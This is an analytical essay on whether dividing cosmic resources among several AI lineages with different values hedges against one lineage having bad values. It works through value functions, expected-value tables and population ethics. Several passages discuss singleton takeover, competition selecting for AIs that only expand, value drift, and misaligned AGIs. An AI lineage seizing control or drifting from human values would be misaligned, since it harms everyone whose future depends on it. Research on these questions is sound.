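# Returns to resources and the worth of a minority AI lineage's share of the cosmos

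## What is the question, and why would anyone want several AI lineages?

If AI systems come to run most of civilisation, and civilisation spreads beyond the solar system, several groups of AI systems with different values may control the distant future, rather than just one. In a simple case, ten such groups divide the reachable universe equally. One has good values, and the other nine use their shares for things that are neither good nor bad. How good is that future?

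If value grows in proportion to resources, the good group, with a tenth of the reachable universe, achieves only a tenth of the value the whole could have yielded. But a tenth is still enormous, and if nearly everything worth having fits into a small part of it, the good group does almost as well as it would have with everything. Which case is closer to the truth matters when deciding whether one AI project should win outright or several should survive side by side.

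### Terms and a scale

An AI lineage is a family of AI systems that descend from one another by copying, further training or building successors, and that pass on their values. A million copies of one system make up one lineage, so a future with many AI systems can still depend on a single choice of values. "Good" here is a placeholder for whatever the right values turn out to be. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly uses the moral system that its author would endorse on reflection as a placeholder.

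Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, a light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The philosopher Toby Ord named the region within that distance the affectable universe, and in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) he estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. That number is an upper limit, since ships that average half the speed of light would get only half as far and so reach roughly an eighth of the volume. Delay matters much less, because the region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year and takes some 50 million years to lose one per cent. All these figures assume that the standard model of cosmology is right about the accelerating expansion, which Ord does not treat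 as settled.

A lineage's share, *s*, is the fraction of all cosmic resources it controls. Because *s* is a fraction, most of the uncertainty about the total doesn't affect it. In the opening case the good lineage has *s* = 0.1, or about two billion galaxies if the ceiling is within reach.

The scale for value comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). Extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity has value 0, and the best feasible future has value 1. The paper defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

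Moorhouse and MacAskill define the numbers in between using gambles. A future has the value 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. A future could therefore be wonderful by any ordinary standard and still score 0.1, if the best feasible future is very much better. The scale cannot represent moral views on which certain outcomes cannot be compared.

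On this scale, the question is how value grows with the share of resources put to good use. The value function V(*s*) is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that results when a share *s* goes to good use and the rest produces nothing. Value is linear if V(*s*) = *s*, so that one per cent of the resources yields one per cent of the value. It is saturating if V(*s*) rises quickly and then levels off, so that further resources add almost nothing. The saturation point is the share at which most of the attainable value has been reached.

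### The hedge argument

To hedge, in this setting, is to divide resources among lineages with different values so that not everything rests on one choice. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People may be wrong about which values are good, or may fail to build an AI that has the values they chose.
2. If one lineage takes everything, the whole future rests on one choice of values.
3. With several lineages that have different values, it is likelier that at least one of them is good.
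4. A good lineage with a minority share still achieves much of what it would have achieved with everything.

If all four hold, several lineages are better than one.

History supports the worry about error. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the beginnings of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims could not see that these arrangements were wrong. They expect harder questions ahead. Today the rival theories of wellbeing (pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge) mostly recommend the same things, because money, health and education serve all of them. The theories would no longer agree in a civilisation that could design minds as it liked. It could fill galaxies with blissful beings that have no friendships and understand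 nothing, which would be close to ideal on one theory but waste almost everything on another.

A single lineage would, almost by definition, put everything on one choice, assuming it could not later notice its mistake and correct it. The point that more lineages give more chances is also sound, within limits. Forethought describes each additional holder of power as another "shot on goal". How much the extra chances help depends on how rare good values are. The essay's guesses for the share of people who would, after reflection, devote most of their resources to the right values range from one in four to one in a million. Those guesses are about people, not AI systems, but if good lineages were as rare as one in ten thousand, ten lineages would hardly be safer than one. Lineages that share training data and methods may also share their mistakes, in which case ten of them provide fewer than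 ten chances.

The last premise is the one at issue, since someone can accept the other three and still see no point in hedging. Suppose each lineage has a one in ten chance of being good. If a worthless future counts the same as extinction, letting a single lineage take everything has an expected value of 0.1 on the scale. If value is linear in resources, ten lineages with equal shares, one of them good, are also worth 0.1, so hedging removes the risk without raising the expected value. If value levels off well before a lineage has a tenth of the universe, the same ten lineages are worth nearly 1, assuming the good lineage keeps its tenth and none of the others undoes what it achieves.

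### Who wants many centres of AI power, and who wants one

The closest thing in the literature to the opening case is a thought experiment by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, and compare a world under one such system with a world of many, about ten per cent of which are on humanity's side. They prefer the world of many because those systems would advocate for humanity, and people could have influence through coalitions even without a majority, as small states do in international politics. But they worry that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" if the systems fight one another for a long time, and they accept that a high enough risk of this might make a single system safer.

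They want to secure human survival and a say in events, though, not a large fraction of the best feasible future. Survival takes very little of the universe's resources. Their comparison in effect assumes that value levels off as resources grow, so a reader who thinks value is linear in resources could agree with every step and still count the outcome as a loss of nine tenths of the value.

A different reason for wanting many systems is that people learn from failures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world under one all-controlling AI, a "singleton", with a world of many AIs of roughly equal power. A singleton must have the right values at the first attempt, whereas if no system can take over, later and better systems replace a flawed one. The essay's example is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Safety researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align it without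 seeing it, but a few years of trial and error on earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. This is a case for several attempts over time. If those attempts succeed, good values end up common and the question of what a small share is worth doesn't arise, so the argument lends little support to leaving a good lineage in a permanent minority.

The same essay gives the main case against many centres. Nobody can ensure that every system in a large population has good values, and systems that start with good values may lose them. An AI that devotes part of its effort to helping people expands more slowly than one that devotes everything to expansion, so competition may favour AIs that only expand. Values may also drift as systems learn from one another, and most directions of drift lead away from what humans care about.

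*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post inviting work on decentralised AI, adds to these worries the spread of dangerous biotechnology and cyberattack tools to many hands, constant attempts at takeover, and traps in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. A single authority could in principle police all of this. But the post also warns that such an authority might lock in bad values permanently, attract ruthless people to its upper ranks, fail all at once, or provoke rivals into striking before it is complete. The post concludes only that having many centres of power deserves far more study than it gets, not that it is better.

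Several writers favour plurality for reasons that have little to do with shares of the cosmos. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, warns that if all AI systems share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them, whereas systems with different values would help contain it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, draw on research into how science and organisations work to argue that intellectual progress comes from diverse groups rather than single minds. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* argues from history that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for their people's freedom and wellbeing, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is an exception. These may be good reasons to want many AI systems in the coming decades, but they concern how well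 a world of many minds works and corrects itself. Someone could accept all of them without having any view about what two billion galaxies are worth compared with twenty.

Forethought does make that comparison, and its models favour between ten thousand and a million holders of power, each about as different from the others as two randomly chosen people. The essay assumes that the right values are linear, and the gain comes from trade. If most holders of power care mainly about nearby galaxies, the few with good values can get the distant ones by giving up little in return. A small initial share can therefore be worth a lot even without saturation. The essay adds that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity, and that the danger of a single destructive actor weakens it.

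### Three ways to total up a divided future

The disagreement about minority shares closely resembles a question in economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer asked how the amount of a public good, something everyone enjoys once it exists, depends on what each member of a community contributes. Economists usually assumed that contributions add up, but Hirshleifer pointed out other possibilities.

In the ordinary case, summation, the total is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, where each *x* is one member's contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city wall whose strength depends on its builders' combined labour. Under the weakest-link rule, the total is the smallest contribution, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Hirshleifer's example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch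 of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest. Another example is a convoy that has to keep to the speed of its slowest ship. Under the best-shot rule, the total is the largest contribution, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, where one successful deflection saves everyone and a second effort adds nothing.

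Hirshleifer wanted to know when people would leave the work to others. Only his rules for adding up contributions apply to AI lineages, where each lineage's contribution is the value it would achieve on its own.

If value is linear in resources, the values of the lineages' shares simply add up. Two good lineages out of ten are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference how the good resources are divided between them.

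If value saturates and each lineage's share is above the saturation point, the case is close to best-shot. One good lineage brings the total near the ceiling and a second can add very little, as with the asteroid. The hedge argument relies on this, which is why it depends so much on having at least one good lineage and so little on how large that lineage is. This no longer holds when shares are very small. If the saturation point is one per cent and each lineage holds a thousandth of a per cent, no good lineage gets near the ceiling alone, and the total again depends on how much they achieve together.

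Other rules fall between these. Cornes (2007) treats best-shot and weakest-link as the extreme cases of "better shot" and "weaker link" situations, in which the best or worst contribution counts for more than the others but the others still count. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, describes the rules between weakest-link and summation by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights of one produce summation, while a weight of one on the smallest and zero on the rest produces weakest-link. A value function that flattens gradually, so that a tenth of the universe yields perhaps half of the attainable value, belongs between summation and best-shot.

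Neither linear nor saturating value produces a weakest-link total, because V(*s*) describes only what good use of resources achieves. The weakest-link rule applies if one bad lineage can ruin the whole, either by attacking the others or by creating enough suffering to outweigh everything good. In that case, adding lineages makes matters worse. Varian likewise finds that systems that depend on their least careful member become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include a very careless one. But Brooks, objecting to the island story, points out that an islander who distrusts his neighbours can build a dyke around all his own land so that their neglect cannot flood him. A good lineage that could defend its borders would be similarly protected from attack, though a border would do nothing about suffering beyond it.

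## How much is a one per cent share worth, and when does spreading resources pay?

One per cent of cosmic resources is about 200 million galaxies, if 20 billion are within reach. A good lineage that held them might achieve nearly everything worth achieving or almost nothing, depending on the shape of the value function V(*s*). For ordinary-looking shapes, the share's worth can be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.91.

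### What one per cent is worth

If value is linear in resources, a one per cent share is worth 0.01 of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of that future's value.

Value might instead rise with the square root of resources, V(*s*) = √*s*, so that doubling the value takes four times the resources. One per cent is then worth 0.1, ten times as much as under linear value. But a square-root curve never really levels off, and going from half of the cosmos to all of it still adds 0.29. A function that can level off much sooner is

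V(*s*) = *s*(1 + *k*) / (*s* + *k*)

Here *k* is a positive number that determines how early the curve flattens. When *k* is small, a share of size *k* yields about half of the attainable value. The factor 1 + *k* scales the curve so that the whole cosmos is worth 1. With *k* = 0.001, a one per cent share is worth 0.01 × 1.001 / 0.011, or 0.91. With *k* = 1, it is worth 0.01 × 2 / 1.01, just under 0.02.

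| Value function | Share of 0.1% | Share of 1% | Share of 10% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, *s*² | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Linear, *s* | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Levelling off, *k* = 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Levelling off, *k* = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Square root, √*s* | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Levelling off, *k* = 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
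| Levelling off, *k* = 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The square is there mainly for contrast. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very implausible that value rises faster than resources.

Every row below the linear one has diminishing returns, meaning that each further galaxy adds less than the one before. A one per cent share can still be worth only 0.02. Diminishing returns guarantee only that the share is worth at least 0.01, because a curve that starts at 0, ends at 1 and bends downwards all the way can't dip below the straight line between those points. The share could be worth barely more than that, or nearly 1.

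A small share can secure much of the possible value only if the saturation point is at or below the share's own size. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent. With the levelling-off function, reaching half the value requires a share of *k*/(1 + 2*k*), and reaching 90 per cent requires 0.9*k*/(0.1 + *k*). A lineage with one per cent of the cosmos therefore achieves a mostly great future only if *k* is no more than about 0.01, and a near-best one only if *k* is no more than about 0.0011. If *k* = 1, a near-best future requires 82 per cent of all resources, and under square-root value it requires 81 per cent.

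Knowing what one share is worth doesn't settle the whole curve, either. Square-root value and the levelling-off function with *k* = 0.1 give exactly the same value for a one per cent share, but a ten per cent share is worth 0.32 on the first and 0.55 on the second.

The shape also determines how much it matters whether a good lineage gets a slightly larger share. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that if different groups divide up space, the future could have anywhere from about 0 to 100 per cent of its possible value, depending on how much of space is controlled by groups pursuing the good, so slightly increasing their share slightly improves the long-run future. Under linear value, this is true whatever share they already have, and each percentage point of the cosmos adds 0.01. With *k* = 0.001, a good lineage's first percentage point adds 0.91, its second adds 0.04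 and its eleventh adds less than 0.001. Someone with that value function should care a lot about whether a good lineage gets a small share and hardly at all about how much more it gets.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the scale in terms of gambles, so each of these numbers implies which gambles are worth taking. If a one per cent share is worth 0.91, someone who could guarantee that share to a good lineage should refuse to swap it for a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If value is linear, the same person should swap it for a 2 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would balk at one of these choices, and some would probably balk at both.

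Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views whose rankings of gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions of expected utility theory. Anyone with such a view ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average value, so we can compare one lineage with several by working out that average for each.

### Ten lineages with a one in ten chance each

The simplest version of the hedge argument assumes that exactly one of ten lineages turns out to be good. But if each lineage has a one in ten chance of being good, all ten might be worthless, or three might be good.

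Suppose that *n* lineages each hold 1/*n* of the resources. Each is good with probability *p*, independently of the others. Resources held by lineages that are not good produce nothing, good or bad.

Under linear value the number of lineages makes no difference to the expected value. To see why, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if lineage *i* is good and 0 if it isn't. The share of the cosmos in good hands is then

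*S* = (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*

Each *X*ᵢ has an average of *p*, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average of *S* is *np*/*n* = *p*. The expected value is therefore the same for any number of lineages. The lineages don't need to be independent, because averages add up in the same way when they are correlated.

Dividing resources among more independent lineages narrows the range of likely outcomes. The variance of *S* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so ten lineages have a tenth of the variance of one. If *p* = 0.1, a single lineage gives a 10 per cent chance that all resources go to good use and a 90 per cent chance that none do. With ten lineages, the chance that none do falls to 35 per cent. The chance that exactly a tenth goes to good use is 39 per cent, with a 19 per cent chance of two tenths and a 7 per cent chance of three tenths or more. The average is 0.1 in both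 cases.

Economists have long known the same thing about investments. Samuelson (1967) notes in *General Proof that Diversification Pays* that dividing money equally among independent investments with identical odds gives the same average gain as putting it all into one of them, with the smallest possible variance.

If value is linear, lower variance is not an advantage in itself. A person's value function comes from their choices among gambles, so it already includes their attitude to risk. Someone who would give up a little expected value for a safer spread of outcomes does not have a linear value function.

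Now suppose that a single lineage's share is always enough for the full value. The future is then worth 1 unless every lineage fails. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the expected value is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. The levelling-off function with *k* = 0.001 gives almost the same figure, because a tenth of the cosmos is already worth 0.99.

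Other shapes take slightly more arithmetic, because two good lineages are worth more than one but not exactly twice as much. If value rises with the square root of resources, we multiply the value of each possible number of good lineages by its probability and add the results: 0.39 × √0.1 for exactly one, plus 0.19 × √0.2 for two, plus 0.06 × √0.3 for three, and so on, which comes to about 0.25. If value rises with the square of resources, the calculation is shorter because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected value is 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019.

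The next table does the same for other numbers of lineages, always with *p* = 0.1.

| Value function | 1 lineage | 2 lineages | 10 lineages | 100 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one share is enough | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Square root | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Levelling off, *k* = 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.011 |

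Spreading resources can raise expected value even when a small share is worth little. In the row for *k* = 1, a one per cent share is worth scarcely more than under linear value, yet dividing the cosmos among ten lineages raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.17. The curve bends too gently to make a very small share valuable, but it bends enough between a tenth and the whole for spreading to help. The gain is modest, and dividing the cosmos among more than ten lineages adds almost nothing to it.

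Even when any one share is enough, the gain from spreading depends heavily on *p*. With ten lineages, the gain is largest when each has about a 23 per cent chance of being good, and spreading then raises the expected value from 0.23 to 0.92. The gain is much smaller when good lineages are very rare or very common. If nine in ten are good, for example, spreading can add at most a tenth of the total value.

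### When spreading makes things worse

Under square value, the same division among ten lineages cuts the expected value from 0.10 to 0.019. Dividing resources lowers expected value whenever large successes are worth disproportionately more than small ones. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket*, a post about when that advice fails, describes a gambler in Casablanca who must win at dice to escape the Nazis. Staking everything on one throw gives a 1 in 36 chance of escape. If the gambler splits the stake over five throws, all five must win, and the chance of that is less than two in a hundred million. The gambler should stake everything at once, because smaller winnings aren't enough to escape.

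A similar problem could arise without square value, because a good civilisation may need some minimum scale to achieve much and gain little from resources beyond that. Suppose that value is 1 if good lineages hold at least a fifth of the cosmos and 0 otherwise, and that each lineage still has a one in ten chance of being good. Five equal lineages then have a 41 per cent chance of success, since only one has to be good. Ten have a 26 per cent chance, since at least two have to be good. With fifty, at least ten have to be good, and the chance is about 2 per cent, well below the 10 per cent for a single lineage. With a threshold like this, the best number of lineages is the largest for which each share still meets the threshold alone.

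If value has diminishing returns from the first galaxy onwards, adding more independent lineages with the same odds never lowers the expected value, though the gain may be very small.

### Jensen's inequality

The general rule behind these results is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If a curve bends downwards, the value of the average amount is at least as great as the average of the values. The inequality reverses if the curve bends upwards, and the two are equal if it is a straight line.

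In one future, half of the cosmos is certain to go to good use. In another, a coin toss decides whether all of it or none of it does. On average, half goes to good use in both. The coin toss is worth 0.5 under linear, square-root and square value. The certain half is also worth 0.5 under linear value, but 0.71 under square-root value and 0.25 under square value.

With diminishing returns, the value curve never falls below the straight line from 0 to 1, so V(*S*) is at least *S* however many lineages turn out to be good, and the expected value of spreading is at least *p*. By Jensen's inequality, it is at most V(*p*), the value of having a fraction *p* of the cosmos held by good lineages for certain. As the number of independent lineages grows, the good fraction gets closer to *p* and the expected value approaches V(*p*). Under square-root value with *p* = 0.1, this limit is 0.32, and going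 from a hundred lineages to a million would add less than 0.01.

Economists have a more intuitive way to see why one lineage is the riskier choice. Rothschild and Stiglitz describe a riskier gamble as a safer one with added noise that doesn't change the average, and show that everyone whose utility has diminishing returns prefers the gamble without the noise. Imagine that ten lineages have divided the cosmos equally and then draw lots, with the winner taking everything. If three of the ten are good, the draw replaces a certain 30 per cent of the cosmos in good hands with a 30 per cent chance of all of it, which adds noise without changing the average. Before anyone knows which lineages are good, drawing lots is equivalent to one lineage having everything from the start.

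This explains why dividing resources beats staking everything on one lineage, but it doesn't show that the shares should be equal. Samuelson proved that equal shares are best for independent investments with identical odds, given any smooth utility function that bends downwards throughout. Because the investments are interchangeable, moving money between them can't help when all have the same amount, and the downward bend makes equal division the only best choice. Samuelson notes that his proof closely follows an older one showing that equal incomes maximise total utility among identical people.

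### Before and after the shares are fixed

Suppose a hundred lineages control equal shares of the distant future, each had a one per cent chance of being good, and one of them is. If value is linear in resources, the good lineage achieves one per cent of the possible value and the other 99 per cent is lost. This result can make dividing the cosmos look like a terrible mistake.

But that comparison depends on knowing which lineage is good, and nobody knew that before the shares were fixed. The alternative to dividing the cosmos was to give all of it to one lineage that had a 99 per cent chance of being worthless, which also had an expected value of 0.01. Under linear value, then, creating a hundred small lineages was no worse a choice beforehand than giving everything to one, even though a small good lineage achieves little once the shares are fixed.

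*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* mixes the two situations in one question. It asks readers to rank four options from best to worst for humanity: a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a ten per cent chance of being aligned, one aligned AGI alongside nine unaligned ones, ten alongside ninety, and a thousand alongside nine thousand. Only the first option is a gamble, because the number of aligned systems is certain in the others. If the unaligned systems are harmless and value is linear in resources, all four options are worth 0.1. If a tenth of the cosmos is instead enough for nearly all the value, the single AGI is still worth 0.1 while the others are worth nearly 1. Ten AGIs with an independent ten per cent chance each, which isn't among the options, would then be worth about 0.65.

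The value of finding out which lineages are good also depends on how value scales with resources. Suppose a perfect test is applied to ten lineages before anyone divides the cosmos, and each has an independent one in ten chance of being good. If at least one passes, one that passes gets everything, so the expected value is 0.65 whatever the shape of the value function. If value is linear in resources, the expected value without the test is 0.10, so the test adds 0.55. If any one share is enough for full value, dividing the cosmos equally already gives 0.65, so the test adds nothing.

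I think this difference between the two shapes is underrated. Someone who thinks value saturates early can divide resources among the lineages and stop worrying about which is which. Hedging doesn't remove that worry for someone who thinks value is linear, and they have a strong reason to delay any permanent division until people understand the lineages better.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 0.65 depends on several assumptions besides the shape of value, including that every lineage keeps the share it starts with. If competition shrank a good lineage from a tenth of the cosmos to a thousandth, the lineage would lose 99 per cent of its value if value were linear in resources. With *k* = 0.001 it would lose about half, falling from 0.99 to 0.50.

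The calculation also leaves out trade, which could make a good lineage's share worth more than V(*s*). Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that the gains from trade could be enormous when the parties' aims are compatible, but are unlikely to be large when each party values resources linearly and wants to use them in very particular ways.

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ also assumes that bad lineages do no harm. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that, on views where value has a ceiling, a significant good share gets close to the ceiling only if the other groups don't produce anything bad. If they do, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, the future as a whole could be worse than extinction even though a good lineage has achieved almost everything it could.

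The lineages also have to be independent for 0.65 to be right. The discussion of the Godzilla question raises another reading of "a 10% chance of alignment", in which there is a ten per cent chance that all the systems are aligned and a ninety per cent chance that none are. On that reading, ten lineages are worth 0.1 under every value function in the table, the same as one.

Finally, real developers probably wouldn't all have the same chance of success. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives the example of one firm with a 10 per cent chance of developing ambitiously aligned AI and another with a 4 per cent chance. It also notes that, because of luck, the firm that invests most in safety may not end up with the most aligned system. Suppose each firm's system starts an independent lineage. Under linear value, the lineage with the 10 per cent chance should get everything,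 since an equal split lowers the expected value from 0.10 to 0.07. If any share is enough, both should get one, which raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.136.

If value grows with the square root of resources, the result falls in between. An equal split is slightly worse than giving everything to the better prospect, with an expected value of 0.097 against 0.100. The best division gives 88 per cent of the resources to the better prospect and 12 per cent to the other, for an expected value of 0.107. So with unequal odds, diminishing returns can favour some spreading without favouring an equal division, though in this example even the best division gains very little.

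Charitable donors face a similar choice. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* notes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, have often argued against diversifying. They reason that if each extra donation does about as much good as the last, an individual donor should fund only the most cost-effective option. The post objects that this ignores a lot of uncertainty. A donor may be unable to justify any one set of probabilities over all the others, so there may be no clear best option. Anyone choosing between AI lineages would have at least as much trouble defending a figure of 10 per cent for one and 4 per cent for another.

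## Why might value be proportional to resources?

On some moral views, value is linear in resources because each region of space adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. On others, value has diminishing returns across the universe as a whole, but our civilisation is too small a part of the universe for returns to diminish much over the resources it can affect. If either is right, a one per cent share of those resources is worth about one per cent as much as the whole, and dividing them among lineages doesn't raise expected value.

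### Adding up region by region

Total utilitarians hold that the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it. A happy life then adds the same amount whether the universe contains ten other people or ten trillion. The philosophers Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call views with this feature additive. If the people in a world have lifetime wellbeing *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ, an additive view gives the world the value

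*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

where *f* turns one person's wellbeing into that person's contribution. For total utilitarians, *f*(*w*) is just *w*. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount *c*, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above *c*. Prioritarians, who care more about people who are badly off, choose an *f* that bends downwards. That bend concerns how well off each person is and not how many people there are, so two equally good galaxies are still worth twice as much as one.

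The step from people to resources needs one more assumption, that twice the resources can support twice as much of whatever is valuable. In *Better Futures*, a collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) grants that this can fail on familiar scales. A second steel mill may be less useful than the first, and a larger civilisation may gain from specialisation and trade. But on the largest scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so a civilisation can repeat the best use of one galaxy in the next. So on these views, even a perfect society achieves only one part in 20 billion of the possible value if it is confined to the Milky Way.

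Average utilitarians reject additivity because they judge a world by the average wellbeing of the people in it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1, and a choice between raising them all to 2 and creating new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers to create the new people if there are enough of them. An average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people, even if the new people would fill every galaxy.

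On the total view, for any population with wonderful lives, there is a better and much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people would rather be average utilitarians than accept it. But Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging doesn't avoid the problem once other people already exist. If the existing population is large and has an average wellbeing of zero, an average utilitarian should sometimes prefer adding a vast number of barely good lives to adding a smaller number of wonderful ones. If the existing average is positive, on the average view it can even be better to add some miserable people than to add many more people whose lives are slightly good.

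Average utilitarians are also easy to manipulate. Suppose they run the Milky Way while total utilitarians run Andromeda. The Andromedans can create an enormous number of small creatures with bland lives and send proof of it. Average welfare in the universe is then close to zero whatever happens in the Milky Way, so by their own view its rulers should act almost exactly as total utilitarians would. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this counts heavily against averaging, since nearly everyone can be exploited in some way.

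Additivity doesn't guarantee linear value, though. MacAskill lists three projects that could give even a classical utilitarian diminishing returns. The first is to look for a way to create infinite value. The second is acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never communicate cooperate by working out what the others would do. The third is to bargain with whoever is running our universe as a simulation, if anyone is. In each case, a utilitarian would pursue the best prospects first, so later resources would achieve less. All three projects are speculative, and MacAskill isn't sure that they would produce diminishing returns, because if resources can create infinite value, a utilitarian might still want as much of it as possible.

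### A small part of a large universe

Someone who rejects additivity may still end up with linear value. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, which are universe-wide views in the terms used here. The argument takes four steps:

1. The value of the universe rises with the amount of good in it, but each addition counts for less than the one before.
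2. The universe contains a great deal of good that our civilisation can't affect.
3. Our civilisation therefore moves the total only a short way along the curve.
4. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so what our civilisation adds is nearly proportional to the resources it puts to good use.

The stretch is short because the universe is much larger than the part we could reach. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, twenty times the number within reach. Astronomers have found no sign that space curves back on itself, which implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. It is therefore at least 154 times larger than the part we could reach, with no known upper limit. If good civilisations are equally common everywhere, at least 153 times as much good exists elsewhere as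 our own civilisation could ever create.

Square-root value shows how much difference this makes. When nothing else exists, a one per cent share is worth √0.01, or 0.1. If the square root applies to the good in the whole universe and 153 units of it exist elsewhere, the share is worth

(√153.01 − √153) / (√154 − √153) = 0.01002

The curve is the same, but almost all of the bend has gone.

AI safety researchers have debated a version of this argument online that relies on quantum mechanics rather than distant galaxies. On the many-worlds interpretation, which physicists still dispute, every quantum event splits the world into branches, so that each possible outcome happens in some branch. Suppose that what ultimately matters is the number of happy people across all branches, and that each additional happy person adds slightly less value. That number is enormous, and what happens in our branch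 barely changes it. Each additional happy person in our branch therefore adds almost the same value as the last, which makes value approximately linear in the number of happy people here. The same reasoning applies to any sufficiently large multiverse.

Both versions require our resources to cover only a short stretch of the curve, compared with the distance over which its slope changes. Our resources could be a tiny part of the universe and still fail that condition. Suppose each extra galaxy put to good use shrinks the gap between the universe's value and its ceiling by the same proportion. The curve then has the same relative shape wherever our civilisation starts on it. If putting one per cent of our cosmic resources to good use closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap, a one per cent share is worth 0.63 times as much as all our resources put to good use, even in an enormous universe.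 Someone with this value function would have to think that our entire future adds almost nothing to the universe, which is hard to believe. But they could still think that a small share achieves most of what little our civilisation can add.

### What happens to average utilitarianism

Tarsney and Thomas prove the general point for a range of non-additive views. They separate the people a choice affects from a background population that exists either way. As the background grows, average utilitarians come to rank options exactly as critical-level utilitarians do, with the background's average wellbeing as the critical level.

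The proof for average utilitarianism is short. Suppose that *Z* people exist in the background with an average wellbeing of *c*, and that a civilisation adds *X* people with an average of *w*. The overall average changes by

*X*(*w* − *c*) / (*X* + *Z*)

When *Z* is far larger than *X*, the denominator hardly depends on *X*. The change is then proportional to *X*(*w* − *c*), so doubling the number of new people doubles the change.

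The same formula gives a value function for a good lineage. Suppose that all cosmic resources together could support *N* people, so a share *s* supports *sN*, and that the other lineages create nobody. Dividing the change in the average by the change when *s* = 1 gives

V(*s*) = *s*(1 + *k*) / (*s* + *k*), with *k* = *Z*/*N*

This is the levelling-off function from earlier. Here *k* is the size of the background population relative to the largest population our civilisation could create.

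The table shows the value of a one per cent share for different backgrounds. The size of the background is the amount of good in it for the square root and the logarithm, and the number of people in it for average wellbeing.

| Background, compared with the most our civilisation could add | Square root of the total | Logarithm of the total | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.076 | 0.347 | 0.910 |
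| One hundredth | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.505 |
| Equal | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 153 times as much | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

These views differ greatly when the background is small but very little when it is large. With the largest background, even dividing the cosmos among infinitely many lineages, each with a one in ten chance, would raise the expected value by less than 0.001.

Tarsney and Thomas find the same pattern for views on which extra lives have diminishing value and for many that penalise inequality, although the inequality views come to resemble prioritarianism. One exception is a view that ranks lives from lowest to highest wellbeing and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. Given a large background population, this view sometimes implies that adding one excellent life does more harm than any number of even better lives could make up for, which Tarsney and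 Thomas call crazy.

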